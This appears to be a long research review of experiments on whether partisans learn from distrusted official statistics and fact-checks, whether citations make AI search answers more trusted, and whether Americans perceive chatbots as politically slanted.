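The two accounts are difficult to tell apart because they predict much of the same partisan behaviour. For example, people rate unwelcome evidence as poor, but Coppock shows that a Bayesian would do so too. In his example, climate sceptics think that only 5% of studies are good, and that a good study would find warming 1% of the time and a bad one 95% of the time. When a study reports warming, Bayes' rule gives them a 0.05% chance that it is good. When a study reports no warming, the chance is 51%. Their starting beliefs are badly wrong, but they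 haven't distorted the evidence to please themselves or anyone else.

Backlash, when people move away from what they hear, also doesn't prove that motives are at work. *Disagreement Spillovers* (2024) distinguishes distrust of a speaker's competence from distrust of the speaker's preferences, and shows that a Bayesian who distrusts the speaker's preferences strongly enough can move away from the speaker's claim. If Tom thought that officials announced falling crime mainly when crime was rising, his ratio would be below 1.

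To avoid this problem, Thaler asked about 1,000 Americans factual questions, such as what the murder rate was at the end of Barack Obama's presidency, and had them choose a number they thought was as likely to be too high as too low. Each was then told that the true answer was higher, or that it was lower, by a source that was either always right or always wrong. Because they considered both directions equally likely, a Bayesian in their position could learn nothing from the message about which source had sent it. Yet they thought messages that suited their party were nine percentage points more likely to be true.

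This is good evidence that motivated reasoning exists, but the effect is moderate. Near even odds, it roughly amounts to multiplying the odds by 1.2 for a welcome message and dividing them by 1.2 for an unwelcome one. If the same factor applied to an unwelcome crime count, Maria would end at 0.88 instead of 0.90. Tom would end at 0.54 instead of 0.58, losing more than half of what he would otherwise have learned. So motivated reasoning should matter most where trust is already weak.

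It may also affect some people much more than others. In *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (Qiao, 2026), participants guessed which urn a coloured ball had come from. The same colour could point to different urns, depending on which of two explanations was right. More than 60% weighed both explanations, as a Bayesian would, while about 17% adopted whichever fitted better and ignored the other. Paying participants more if one particular urn turned out to be the right one moved beliefs towards that urn by 8.4 points among people who adopted a single explanation and by 0.5 points among the Bayesians. The experiment wasn't about politics, but a reader who switches between "the count is honest" and "they cooked the numbers" may be doing something similar.

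The two accounts make different predictions when an experimenter changes what a fact means politically without changing the evidence for it. Kahan describes an experiment in which people with strong pro-market views found the same evidence of global warming more convincing after reading about geoengineering, a technological fix that made the evidence less awkward to accept because it wouldn't require limits on industry. The accounts also make different predictions about dull subjects. If Tom simply distrusts an agency, he should learn little from any of its figures, including the number of dentists in Ohio. If his distrust is really political, he should readily accept that figure.

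Bad economic news under a Republican president offers another test of whether people reason as Bayesians or from partisan motives. The test can't distinguish the two among Democrats, who have both a reason to find the news credible and a motive to welcome it. But AP-NORC found that many Republicans also suspect that the president's politics influence federal information. Those who think this influence makes the figures look better should find a bad jobs report especially convincing if they are Bayesians, but should look for reasons to dismiss it if they are motivated reasoners.

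People may differ less in their responses than Maria and Tom do. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2022) uses a series of randomised experiments to argue that partisans on both sides change their views in the same direction and by roughly similar amounts. His earlier draft puts the typical change at about five percentage points, of which a third to a half remains after ten days. If official figures work in the same way, then people who tell pollsters that they distrust a source must give it nearly as much weight as everyone else does. Coppock also warns that either theory can explain any result if researchers can choose the ratios or motives afterwards. The predictions below therefore assume that people who report less trust in a source have a lower ratio for it, but still above 1.

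### Five predictions

1. Most people who say they distrust an official source will still move towards its figures, but by less than people who trust it.

2. When one party trusts a record much more than the other, showing both the same AI answer may leave them further apart, even if both move towards the record.

3. A citation will change beliefs mainly among people who trust the record but doubt the chatbot. Those who distrust the record may decide that the chatbot is honest and still not believe the figure.

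4. People who suspect a government of flattering itself will learn more from figures that embarrass it than from figures that make it look good. If they reason as Bayesians, this will be true of the government's own supporters too.

5. If motivated reasoning matters, people will give the same figure from the same source less weight when it hurts their party than when it has no political meaning, and the difference will be largest among those who already distrust the source.

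## Do people learn from sources they say they distrust?

Experiments mostly support the prediction that people will move towards the findings of a source they distrust, though less than other people do. Martel and Rand (2024) provide the most direct evidence in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*. They first tested eight questions about trust in fact-checkers on 1,000 people. They then combined 21 online experiments in which 14,133 Americans read a mix of true and false news headlines. Some participants saw a fact-checker's warning on most of the false headlines, and others saw none. In ten experiments participants rated the headlines' accuracy, and in the other eleven they said how likely they were to share them.

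The warnings reduced belief in the false headlines by 27.6% on average, and by 12.9% among the people who trusted fact-checkers least. These percentages are relative to belief without warnings, so if people without warnings believed 40 of every 100 false headlines, warnings would lower that to about 29 on average and about 35 among the most distrustful. Sharing fell by 24.7% on average and by 16.7% among the most distrustful. Among the most distrustful, then, the warnings had about half their average effect on belief and about two-thirds of their average effect on sharing.

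It is less clear why distrustful people responded at all. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024), a summary of the research, lists five possible reasons. People may accept that one headline is false without changing their minds about fact-checkers in general. They may worry about their reputations, which could explain why the effect on sharing held up better than the effect on belief. Some Republicans may say they distrust fact-checkers mainly to express loyalty to their party. Others may think that fact-checkers are competent but choose their targets unfairly, and people with that view could well have told Pew that fact-checkers favour one side. Finally, a warning may prompt people to look harder at a headline and see for themselves that it is implausible.

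If fact-checks worked only by making people read more closely, the experiments would be a poor guide to official figures. A careful reader can sometimes see through an absurd headline, but nobody can tell whether an unemployment rate is right just by reading it closely. Some evidence suggests that people also take the fact-checker's word. In a review of earlier experiments, He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, report that mistaken warnings can make people trust accurate stories less, which closer reading alone would not easily explain.

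In April and May 2025, a researcher named Graham tested whether partisans are only expressing loyalty by asking more than 2,800 Americans to predict official figures for growth, unemployment and inflation before their release. According to PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*, insincere answers did not account for the split between the parties. That study was about the economy, so distrust of fact-checkers could still be partly insincere. But it doesn't seem to come from ignorance, because in Martel and Rand's first study the party gap in trust was wider among people who knew more about the news and reasoned more analytically.

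### Corrections seldom backfire

Researchers used to worry that corrections might do harm. In 2010 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more confident that the weapons had been found. When a correction strengthens the false belief, it is said to backfire. If this were common, showing a sceptic an official figure could be worse than showing nothing.

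Wood and Porter (2016), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, looked for the backfire effect on 52 issues, in five experiments with more than 10,100 people, and didn't find it on any of them. Participants read misleading statements by politicians of both parties, with or without a correction. According to results quoted in Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections had a statistically significant effect on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives. These percentages don't measure the size of the effect, which did vary with ideology on most issues. In an interview with Poynter (2016), the researchers said that people were "extra happy" to accept a correction that contradicted the other side.

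Wood and Porter recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and its users are not a cross-section of the public. But Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, also found no backlash in three large experiments, one of them on a nationally representative sample. Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues found that Trump supporters randomly assigned to see fact-checks revised their views of election-fraud claims.

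### A campaign aide attacks the FBI's figures

In most of these experiments nobody disputes the information participants receive, but in politics somebody usually does, and the person disputing an official figure may be a politician the reader likes. Nyhan and Reifler joined Wood and Porter to test the effect of such disputes during the 2016 presidential campaign. *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, 2020) is the closest this literature comes to testing how people respond to a disputed official statistic.

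Donald Trump's speech to the Republican convention that summer had described an America with rising crime. In September the researchers randomly assigned 1,203 people from the polling firm Morning Consult, and another 2,983 from Mechanical Turk, to read one of five articles. A control group read about birdwatching. The second group read a news story about Trump's claims. The third read the same story with a fact-check, which cited official statistics showing that violent crime had fallen dramatically over time and that the 2015 homicide rate was half that of 1991. (The text credited "FBI's Bureau of Justice Statistics", although the bureau is a separate part of the Justice Department.)

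The fourth group's story also quoted Trump's campaign chairman, Paul Manafort, rejecting the statistics. In the fifth group's story, he also said the FBI could not be trusted because it had not recommended charging Hillary Clinton over her emails. Everyone then rated the change in crime on a five-point scale, with higher numbers meaning a bigger rise. The table gives the average ratings for the Morning Consult sample, calculated partly from the published regression results.

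| Article | Trump supporters | Clinton supporters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birdwatching | 4.17 | 3.64 | 0.5 |
| Trump's claims | 4.17 | 3.30 | 0.9 |
| Claims and fact-check | 3.31 | 2.70 | 0.6 |
| Claims, fact-check and denial | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.7 |
| Claims, fact-check, denial and attack on the FBI | 3.65 | 2.52 | 1.1 |

The fact-check alone lowered the Trump supporters' average by 0.86 points, at least as much as it lowered the Clinton supporters'. The drop was 0.55 when Manafort's denial was added, and 0.52 when his attack on the FBI was added too. So contradiction from their own side reduced the fact-check's effect on Trump supporters by more than a third, and questioning the FBI's motives made almost no further difference. The margins of error are wide, but the pattern was similar on Mechanical Turk, where the three drops were 0.97, 0.67 and 0.59.

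Trump supporters' views moved a long way towards the fact-check, but even those who saw it without a rebuttal ended slightly above the middle of the scale, so on average they still leaned towards thinking that crime had risen. The attack on the FBI left the two camps further apart than the birdwatching article did, because it weakened the correction for Trump's supporters but not for Clinton's. That difference was statistically significant, but the difference between the attack and Trump's uncorrected claims was not.

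The researchers also asked participants to rate the accuracy of federal crime statistics on a four-point scale. Trump supporters who had read only the claims gave an average rating of 3.0. Those who had read the fact-check gave 2.7, even though their own beliefs about crime had moved towards the figures. Cavallo and colleagues' model of biased statistics predicts both the lower rating and the shift in beliefs.

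The correction had no significant effect on how favourably anyone viewed Trump, possibly because people had already heard his convention claims corrected weeks earlier. The researchers avoided this problem in another experiment, run on the night of the first presidential debate. They asked Mechanical Turk users to watch the debate, then showed them Trump's statement that thousands of jobs were leaving Michigan and Ohio. Half also read that, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, unemployment had fallen in both states and each had gained 70,000 jobs in a year.

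Among the 825 Trump and Clinton supporters in the analysis, the Bureau's figures weakened the belief that unemployment had risen. On a five-point scale, this belief fell by 0.54 points for Trump supporters and 0.34 for Clinton supporters, a difference that was not statistically significant. Five days later, Trump supporters who had seen the figures were a little less likely to say he had won the debate, but their opinion of him and their voting intentions had not changed.

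Neither experiment included a correction of a false claim by Clinton, so they don't show whether Democrats would have behaved the same way. The wording of the fact-checks is another weakness, because Trump had not directly said that crime was higher than in 1991, and a reader could accept the long-term fall and still believe that crime had risen recently. More important, the Trump supporters of 2016 began with a fairly good opinion of federal crime statistics, with a score of 3.0 out of 4, while in YouGov's March 2025 poll about half of Republicans called the count of violent crimes untrustworthy. The experiment shows how people respond to an unwelcome figure when someone they support tells them to ignore it, but it is weaker evidence about people who already distrusted the source.

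### Accepting the figure and moving the blame

People can accept an official figure and still avoid its political implications. *How Getting the Facts Right Can Fuel Partisan Motivated Reasoning* (Bisgaard, 2019) reports four randomised experiments that gave Americans and Danes either good or bad news about economic growth. Government and opposition supporters changed their views of the economy in the same way, but they credited their own party for success and blamed others for failure.

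*Perceiving the Unobservable*, Bisgaard's 2016 doctoral dissertation, describes an earlier version of this work, with 499 to 1,310 participants in each experiment. The Americans also rated arguments about whether President Obama was responsible for the state of the economy. One argument was that he was, because a president can easily raise or cut government spending. Democrats rated this argument much higher after reading that the economy was doing well, and Republicans rated it higher after reading that it was doing badly.

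Bisgaard found the same pattern outside the laboratory, in British surveys from the financial crisis. As the economy collapsed, Labour and Conservative supporters came to agree that things had got worse. But Conservatives became more likely to say that the Labour government was the main influence on the economy, while Labour supporters became less likely to say so.

This doesn't happen with every subject. Nyhan and colleagues tested whether Trump supporters who thought crime had fallen would credit tougher policing and longer sentences, and found no sign that people's explanations followed their politics. Perhaps blame shifts more easily for the economy because voters are used to holding presidents responsible for it. Either way, agreeing on the unemployment rate would settle only part of an argument. Two voters who both accept that the rate is 4% may still disagree about who deserves the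 credit.

### How long corrections last

The largest test of whether corrections last took place in the final two months of the 2020 campaign. In *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation*, Coppock, Gross and colleagues (2022) ran eight experiments with follow-up surveys, using popular false claims and PolitiFact's fact-checks of them. Reading a false claim raised belief in it by an average of 4.3 points on a 100-point scale. Adding the fact-check lowered belief by 10.5 points, and no fact-check backfired.

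*Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections*, a 2026 list of 18 corrections based on a full reproduction of the analysis, puts the share of the effect that remained after a week at 48.9%, not the 66% reported in the article. After more than two weeks the share was 34.3%, not 50%, and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The old percentages came from an earlier draft, and some of the code for the later follow-up had analysed answers from the wrong survey. The researchers followed six false claims for more than two weeks, and the correction still had a detectable effect for only one of them.

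Other results vary. Coppock and colleagues cite two multi-country studies by Porter and Wood, in which about 40% of a correction's effect lasted two weeks, and a study of Covid corrections in the United States and Britain, in which none of it did. About half the effect of a single correction, and perhaps a good deal more, seems to disappear within a week or two. But these experiments generally showed people each correction only once. Official statistics come out every month, and people who keep seeing the same figure may remember it better.

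Fact-checks have small effects on political attitudes, even before those effects fade. Coppock and colleagues asked people to rate the politicians and groups in the false claims from 0 to 100. According to the errata, a fact-check changed ratings by an average of 0.80 points, which is more than three times the published estimate but about a thirteenth of the effect on beliefs. In Porter and Wood's ten-country study, correcting false claims about Covid did not change attitudes towards vaccines. There is at least one exception. Wintersieck found in 2017 that viewers rated a candidate's debate performance more highly when fact-checkers judged the candidate's statements honest. But the participants were students, and they probably had weaker loyalties in that statewide election than in a presidential race.

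A voter may have dozens of reasons for supporting a candidate, and learning that one claim about crime was misleading may not outweigh the others. The two parties can therefore come to share a set of facts without anyone changing their vote. But correct figures alone are unlikely to bring the parties closer on policy.

### How well stated trust predicts learning

How much people say they trust a source predicts how strongly they will respond to it better than whether they will respond at all. Martel and Rand's most distrustful participants responded about half as much as the average, a substantial drop but a much smaller one than the way they talk about fact-checkers would suggest. Party predicts people's responses less well. Martel and colleagues cite two studies in which warnings on Facebook and Twitter posts worked less well on Republicans, but most of the research they review finds little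 or no difference.

Coppock and colleagues found that when a fact-check contradicted a claim that suited Republicans, supporters of both parties changed their beliefs by about the same amount. When it contradicted a claim that suited Democrats, Democrats changed their beliefs considerably more than Republicans did. Simple motivated reasoning would predict the reverse, since Democrats had more reason to resist. The researchers suggest that Democrats may have responded more because they trusted PolitiFact more, or that Republicans may have already seen more of the false claims that suited them, making those beliefs harder to change.

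People sometimes ignore a source altogether. In an experiment by Hobolt and Tilley (2013) on whether British voters hold their own government or the European Union responsible for policy, voters responded to information from the national government but disregarded information from EU officials, whatever they thought of the EU beforehand. But officials have an obvious interest in whom people hold responsible, and voters might have responded more to a statistical agency reporting a count.

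A respected agency's name doesn't guarantee acceptance either. Kiil's *Motivated Political Reasoning*, a study of beliefs about immigration in Denmark, included an experiment in which every claim was true and attributed to Statistics Denmark, the national statistical office. According to PsyPost's *Why voters reject opposing facts*, people still tended to reject the facts that didn't suit them. Some may have moved towards the official figures without fully accepting them, as Trump supporters did on crime.

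Polls may also understate how much people learn, because learning can lower trust. The Trump supporters who read the fact-check ended up with more accurate beliefs about crime and a lower opinion of crime statistics. A poll about trust the next day would have recorded only the increased distrust. But if each unwelcome figure reduces the agency's credibility somewhat, the tenth might persuade people much less than the first, and Nyhan and colleagues tested only one correction at a time.

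Stated trust probably matters more when people can choose whether to look at a source. In Martel and Rand's first study, trust in fact-checkers predicted whether people chose to see warning labels in a later task. The 21 experiments that followed assigned the labels at random, so participants didn't have that choice. Outside an experiment, someone who would have learned from a figure may never see it because she doesn't seek out sources she distrusts.

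## Do citations make an AI answer more trusted, and by whom?

Experiments suggest that links to sources make people trust AI answers slightly more, and that most readers never check whether the links support the answer. In 2024, the increase in trust seems to have been larger among Democrats than among Republicans. But the experiments used many kinds of links, and links to official sources, such as the Bureau of Labor Statistics, might affect trust differently.

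### Identical answers with and without links

In a preregistered study, *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested the effect of references on 4,927 American adults in March and April 2024. They first entered nine queries into Google and saved the answers from its AI search feature, now called AI Overviews. Five queries were about policy disputes: whether gun control reduces crime, immigration takes jobs from Americans, universal healthcare would improve health, civilian oversight of the police affects crime, and taxing the wealthy raises revenue. The other four were about inflation policy, jobs replaced by AI, adult vaccines and the harms of climate change.

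Every participant read all nine answers in a randomly assigned format. One group saw the plain text and knew that an AI had written it. Another saw the same text laid out like an ordinary Google result, and the researchers told them that AI had not written it. A third saw the AI version with clickable references. The remaining groups saw the AI version with either an explanation of how AI search works, a randomly chosen percentage of users who had supposedly found such answers helpful, or coloured highlighting of doubtful statements.

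Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and Li and Aral averaged the ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7. Participants also said how willing they were to share the answer with a friend. The table shows how each version's average scores differed from those of the plain AI answer.

| Version | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | +0.04 | +0.14 |
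| AI with references | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| AI with an explanation | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| AI with other users' feedback | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| AI with highlighting | −0.16 | −0.18 |

References were the only addition that clearly raised trust on average, but only by 0.09 points, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The result is also less certain than the main analysis suggests, because that analysis treats each person's nine ratings as though nine different people had given them. As a check, Li and Aral randomly reshuffled participants among the groups 500 times and counted how often chance produced a difference as large. This happened 3% of the time for references, so the effect is probably real. It happened 27% of the time for the difference in trust between plain AI answers and ordinary search, so the experiment doesn't clearly show that people trusted AI search less, although they were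 less willing to share its answers.

For seven of the queries, Li and Aral also made a version of the answer with one bad reference, either a broken link or a link to an irrelevant page. Trust was 0.02 points lower than with good references, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they left any other links in the answer unchanged, so people may have overlooked the bad one.

Google's own answer about fighting inflation wrongly included raising government spending and cutting taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and it cited an article about fighting deflation. Li and Aral left this answer out of their comparison of good and bad links because its reference was already wrong. Yet inflation was one of the three topics on which adding references significantly raised trust.

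Interviews in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) suggest why a useless link might still increase trust. Several people took the presence of sources as a sign that the AI had actively gathered evidence. A reader who thinks this way may credit the chatbot with doing research but not look at what it found. Several interviewees had also come across invented or inaccessible links, so people may now be more suspicious than Li and Aral's participants in 2024, about a third of whom had never used an AI search engine.

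The other two topics on which references significantly raised trust were police oversight and jobs lost to AI. References had no significant effect on guns, immigration, taxes, healthcare, vaccines or climate change, but links may well have helped a little on some of these six topics. Each person rated each topic only once, so a benefit of average size would fall short of statistical significance more often than not. Still, the effect of references on trust varied between topics by more than chance would explain. One possible reason is that links help less when people have already made up their minds, as views on guns are probably more settled than views on police oversight.

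### Why Democrats may have gained more

Republicans trusted the AI answers more, relative to ordinary search, than Democrats or politically neutral participants did. But adding references raised both trust in the answers and willingness to share them more among Democrats than among Republicans.

The evidence for this party difference is much weaker than the evidence that references help on average. Li and Aral matched their participants to the population on age, gender and ethnicity, but about 58% leaned Democratic and only 24% Republican, so the comparison of answers with and without references involved roughly 390 Republicans and more than 900 Democrats. They report the reshuffling test only for the whole sample. With so few Republicans, a benefit of average size would probably not have passed that test, so Republicans may have gained something from the links too.

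If the difference is real, the argument about chatbots as relays would explain it, since a citation should raise trust most among people who distrust the chatbot but trust what it cites. In 2024 this described Democrats better than Republicans. Democrats were warier of AI search in this experiment and trusted federal agencies far more in AP-NORC's poll that summer.

The Democrats' lead in trust had disappeared by the summer of 2026. By the same argument, a link to a federal agency might now raise Republicans' trust in an answer as much as Democrats', or more. A reversal seems most likely for economic data, which far more Republicans than Democrats trusted in an early 2026 YouGov poll. It seems least likely for the CDC, which Republicans still distrusted more than Democrats did. Republicans would also need some initial doubt about the chatbot for the link to raise their trust.

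This is an inference, because Li and Aral used whatever references Google had supplied, not all of them official, and did not test official sources or any other type separately. If a chatbot's links go mainly to national newspapers, they should still raise Democrats' trust in its answers more than Republicans' in 2026, since Democrats still trust the national press more. Li and Aral also measured how much people trusted an answer, while the relay argument is about how much the answer changes their beliefs.

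Trust in an answer and agreement with claims about its topic can change separately. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025) compared four ways of displaying citations with an answer that had none. The displays had limited effects on how credible people found the answers, but a sidebar that kept the sources in view made people agree more with claims about the topic. An experiment that measures only trust could miss an effect like this.

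### Random links and the few people who check them

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, had 303 users of the survey platform Prolific, including Americans, ask ten questions of their own, whereas Li and Aral chose the questions for their participants.

The website passed each question to ChatGPT and showed at most three sentences of the reply. Participants saw zero, one or five citations, each a small numbered marker that showed a web address when they hovered over it. The site found these links by searching Google for the finished answer, so ChatGPT had not used them to write it. For 87 participants, the site instead showed irrelevant links taken from other people's questions.

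In Ding and colleagues' study, answers without citations scored 7.7 for trust on a scale from 1 to 10, answers with one citation 8.1 and answers with five 8.2. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by about 0.13. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust, but they report no direct test of that smaller increase, which could easily be due to chance. They have stronger evidence that people trusted answers with random links less than answers with relevant ones. Li and Aral found no such difference, perhaps because they replaced only one link in an answer, while Ding and colleagues replaced all of them.

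Participants rarely checked citations. They hovered over one in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or about 10%, and more than half of those who saw citations never checked one. People gave lower ratings to the answers they checked. Ding and colleagues think this is because doubt prompts people to check, though seeing a poor source could also have lowered the rating. When people checked random citations, they trusted the answer about as much as one with no citations, but their trust in the chatbot's later answers did not fall.

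Li and Aral's participants weren't much better at spotting bad links. Those who had references spent about six seconds longer on each page and clicked slightly more, especially at the start. But people trusted their first answer no less when it contained a bad reference than when all its references were good. A company that cites the right official record may therefore get little more trust from most readers than one that adds a plausible link. It should do better with the minority who check, provided they trust the record.

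Liberals checked citations more often than conservatives in Ding and colleagues' experiment. This fits Li and Aral's finding that Democrats were warier of AI search. But Ding and colleagues had only 59 conservative participants, and they don't report whether citations raised trust more in one group than the other.

Participants' trust was about 0.3 points higher for answers to political questions than for other answers. They had written their own questions, and Ding and colleagues suggest that people often phrase political questions in a way that invites an answer they already agree with. The result doesn't show that people would trust an unwelcome political answer, or that a citation would make them more likely to.

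*The Effects of Citations and Confirmation Bias on Trust in Chatbots* (2025) tests that more directly. Researchers had ChatGPT answer questions on issues such as abortion, guns and immigration as a Democrat, a Republican or an independent would, with three citations or none. They showed screenshots of the answers to 66 American liberals and conservatives. Citations had no significant effect on trust, whether or not the answer suited the reader's politics. On a seven-point scale, readers rated answers that suited their politics about half a point higher for competence, and nearly a full point higher for morality, than answers that challenged them. Moderate answers scored almost as high as those that suited the reader's politics.

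The study was too small to detect an effect like the 0.09 points in Li and Aral's experiment, and participants saw screenshots, so they couldn't open the links. Still, what the answer said mattered far more than the citations plausibly could have. The answers were also largely about values, and a source can do more to settle what the unemployment rate is than whether abortion should be legal.

### The missing test of official sources

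No published experiment appears to have randomly varied whether the same AI answer cites official or unofficial sources and reported the results by party. Such an experiment would be the most direct test of whether official records make AI answers more trusted across party lines.

The nearest substitute is *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (Hoq, Facciani and Weninger, 2025), in which 1,000 people rated the accuracy of 21 political headlines. Some people saw a label from Ground News, which classifies news as left, centre or right. Others saw ChatGPT's assessment of whether the headline was accurate, and a control group saw neither. Despite the paper's title, the Ground News labels raised perceived accuracy slightly more on average than ChatGPT's assessments did. But the labels were significantly less persuasive to conservatives than to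 liberals and moderates, while people across the political spectrum gave fairly similar ratings when they saw ChatGPT's assessments.

If people react to an agency's name as they did to Ground News, citing an official source in an AI answer could open a party gap in trust that the answer alone would not. The comparison between Ground News and ChatGPT doesn't establish this, because Ground News is not a public body and its label describes political lean, while ChatGPT rated accuracy. Conservatives may have objected to the type of label rather than the institution behind it.

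Other experiments don't answer this question. A study by He and colleagues compared chatbots with left- and right-leaning news sources. Einarsson and colleagues compared a curated archive with the open web, but used expert reviewers rather than ordinary readers from different parties.

A direct test could show Republicans and Democrats the same answer about unemployment, with a link to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, a link to a newspaper or no link. Asking them to estimate unemployment before and after reading the answer would show whether the link changed beliefs as well as trust. The test would need to cover more than one agency and separate trust in agencies from trust in the politicians in charge of them. In a poll by the health research organisation KFF, 64% of Republicans trusted Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. for reliable health information, compared with three in ten or fewer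 Democrats. People might therefore respond differently to a page with his name on it than to a table that named only the agency.

An experiment that used trust ratings to test whether an official link affects the two parties' supporters differently would have to be large. Even if the difference between the parties were as big as the average effect of references in Li and Aral's experiment, a rough calculation from their results suggests that detecting it reliably would take more than 10,000 people, split evenly between the parties.

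Chatbots already cite official sources often enough for this question to matter. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a study of six AI models' answers about American elections, found that the models cited mostly government sources in response to ordinary questions but relied more on news media when a question contained a false or misleading claim. A voter who asks how the election was stolen is therefore more likely to get a link to a newspaper than one who asks when the polls close. Republicans are less likely than Democrats to trust newspapers.

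## Do people see chatbots as politically biased?

In experiments, Americans tend to see chatbots' answers on controversial issues as leaning left. Many Democrats agree, and people see a slant even when they don't know which company's model wrote the answer. But the questions were mostly about values, such as whether to abolish the death penalty, so the results are a weaker guide to how people would react to an answer that reports an unemployment rate or a certified vote count.

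### How people rated 24 models

In the best-known study, Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford asked 24 models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, 30 political questions (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). The topics included the death penalty, school vouchers, birthright citizenship and transgender rights.

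Participants compared pairs of anonymous answers. In *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, Grimmer told Fox Business that they said whether one answer was more biased, both were, or neither was, and then in which direction. The 10,007 participants made 180,126 judgements, or 18 each. Seeing two answers side by side probably makes omissions easier to notice. The format also prompts people to look for bias, which they may not do when they use a chatbot at home.

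The researchers averaged the judgements into a slant score for each model, with negative scores for a Democratic slant and positive scores for a Republican one. OpenAI's o3 scored −0.17. Participants saw its answers as leaning Democratic on 27 of the 30 topics and as unslanted on the other three. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02. Participants saw its answers as leaning Democratic on six topics, Republican on three and neither way on 21.

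If judgements of Democratic slant count as −1, no slant as 0 and Republican slant as +1, at least four in ten judgements of o3 must have been of no slant or Republican slant. So the leftward slant, though consistent across topics, was far from obvious to everyone. Opposite judgements cancel out in an average, so a score near zero doesn't prove that readers agreed an answer was fair.

On 18 of the 30 questions, participants saw nearly all the models' answers as leaning left. Republicans saw a slant in models from all eight companies and Democrats saw one in models from seven, but Republicans thought it was stronger. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's, which came closest to neutral. xAI's models had the second-strongest perceived left-wing slant, although Elon Musk promotes them as unbiased. The answers were anonymous, so his reputation can't have affected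 the ratings.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also instructed the models to take a neutral stance. Without that instruction, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued that abolishing the death penalty "promotes fairness", and didn't mention victims' families or whether executions deter crime. With it, a Google model gave strong arguments on both sides and noted that the states remain divided. The neutral answers used words such as "balance" and "complex" more often.

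Participants saw less slant in answers from models instructed to be neutral, rated them higher in quality and were more likely to trust them. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, this simple change in instructions reduced perceived slant particularly among Republicans, who had seen the most. Republicans also said they were modestly more interested in using the models in future, though they may not do so.

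### Newer models

All 24 of those models are now out of date, but the same group repeated the test on major models released by late summer 2025. Hall describes the results in *AI's Political Architecture*. Participants again saw every major model except Gemini as noticeably left-leaning, and this time they saw the strongest slant in Grok, xAI's chatbot. Even Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of the five models for which Hall gives results by party.

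Hall also found that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher quality ratings to answers that people had judged unslanted than to answers that leaned their own way. This suggests that readers want balance, but people may call an answer unslanted partly because they like it. The experiment with the neutral instruction is better evidence, because the researchers changed the answers.

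In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on 7,434 Americans. For each of 20 divisive issues, they adapted ten Reddit posts, ranging from neutral questions to angry ones. Five models answered every post. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer from each side's point of view and a balanced answer, which had a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about the trade-offs. Participants stated their positions on four issues and rated one anonymous answer on each.

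The table shows how much people agreed with the statement "I approve of this AI response", from 0 (strong disagreement) to 1 (strong agreement). The two columns group people by their position on the issue, so a Republican who thinks abortion should be legal counts as liberal on that issue.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.69 |
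| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama Maverick | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4 arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4 giving both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Four of the five models pleased liberals more than conservatives when left to answer in their own way. Grok was the exception, but conservatives rated it no higher than GPT-5.4. The gap between the two groups' ratings of Grok was small because liberals rated it lower than the other models. A company that aimed only for equal ratings could therefore get them by giving answers that both sides dislike.

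The balanced answer did much better. Compared with GPT-5.4's usual answer, it raised conservative approval by 0.08 and lowered liberal approval by only 0.03. People approved slightly more of an answer that argued their own side, but they thought the balanced one was almost as fair. The main exceptions were issues on which some people object to hearing the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin", and on abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for the conservative one.

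Ratings of approval, bias and fairness were strongly correlated in this study, although approval can differ from perceived slant, since a reader may dislike an answer for being vague. People also approved less of answers to angry or loaded questions, which suggests that tests with politely worded questions overstate how much people would approve of chatbots' answers in many real arguments.

### Slanted answers and unwelcome facts

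People may see a correct answer as slanted or an incorrect one as neutral, Hall told Harrison, so perceived slant doesn't measure error. He and his colleagues don't think this explains their own results, because most of their questions were about trade-offs between values that facts can't resolve. Stray and colleagues similarly asked whether people favour carbon taxes, not whether the climate is changing.

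This leaves a large gap in the evidence on answers based on official records. Hall's group planned to test questions with clear factual answers, and he thought people might see bias even in a tone of "I'll just tell you facts." If they do, even accurate answers will lose influence. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that people are less persuaded by a chatbot they believe is biased.

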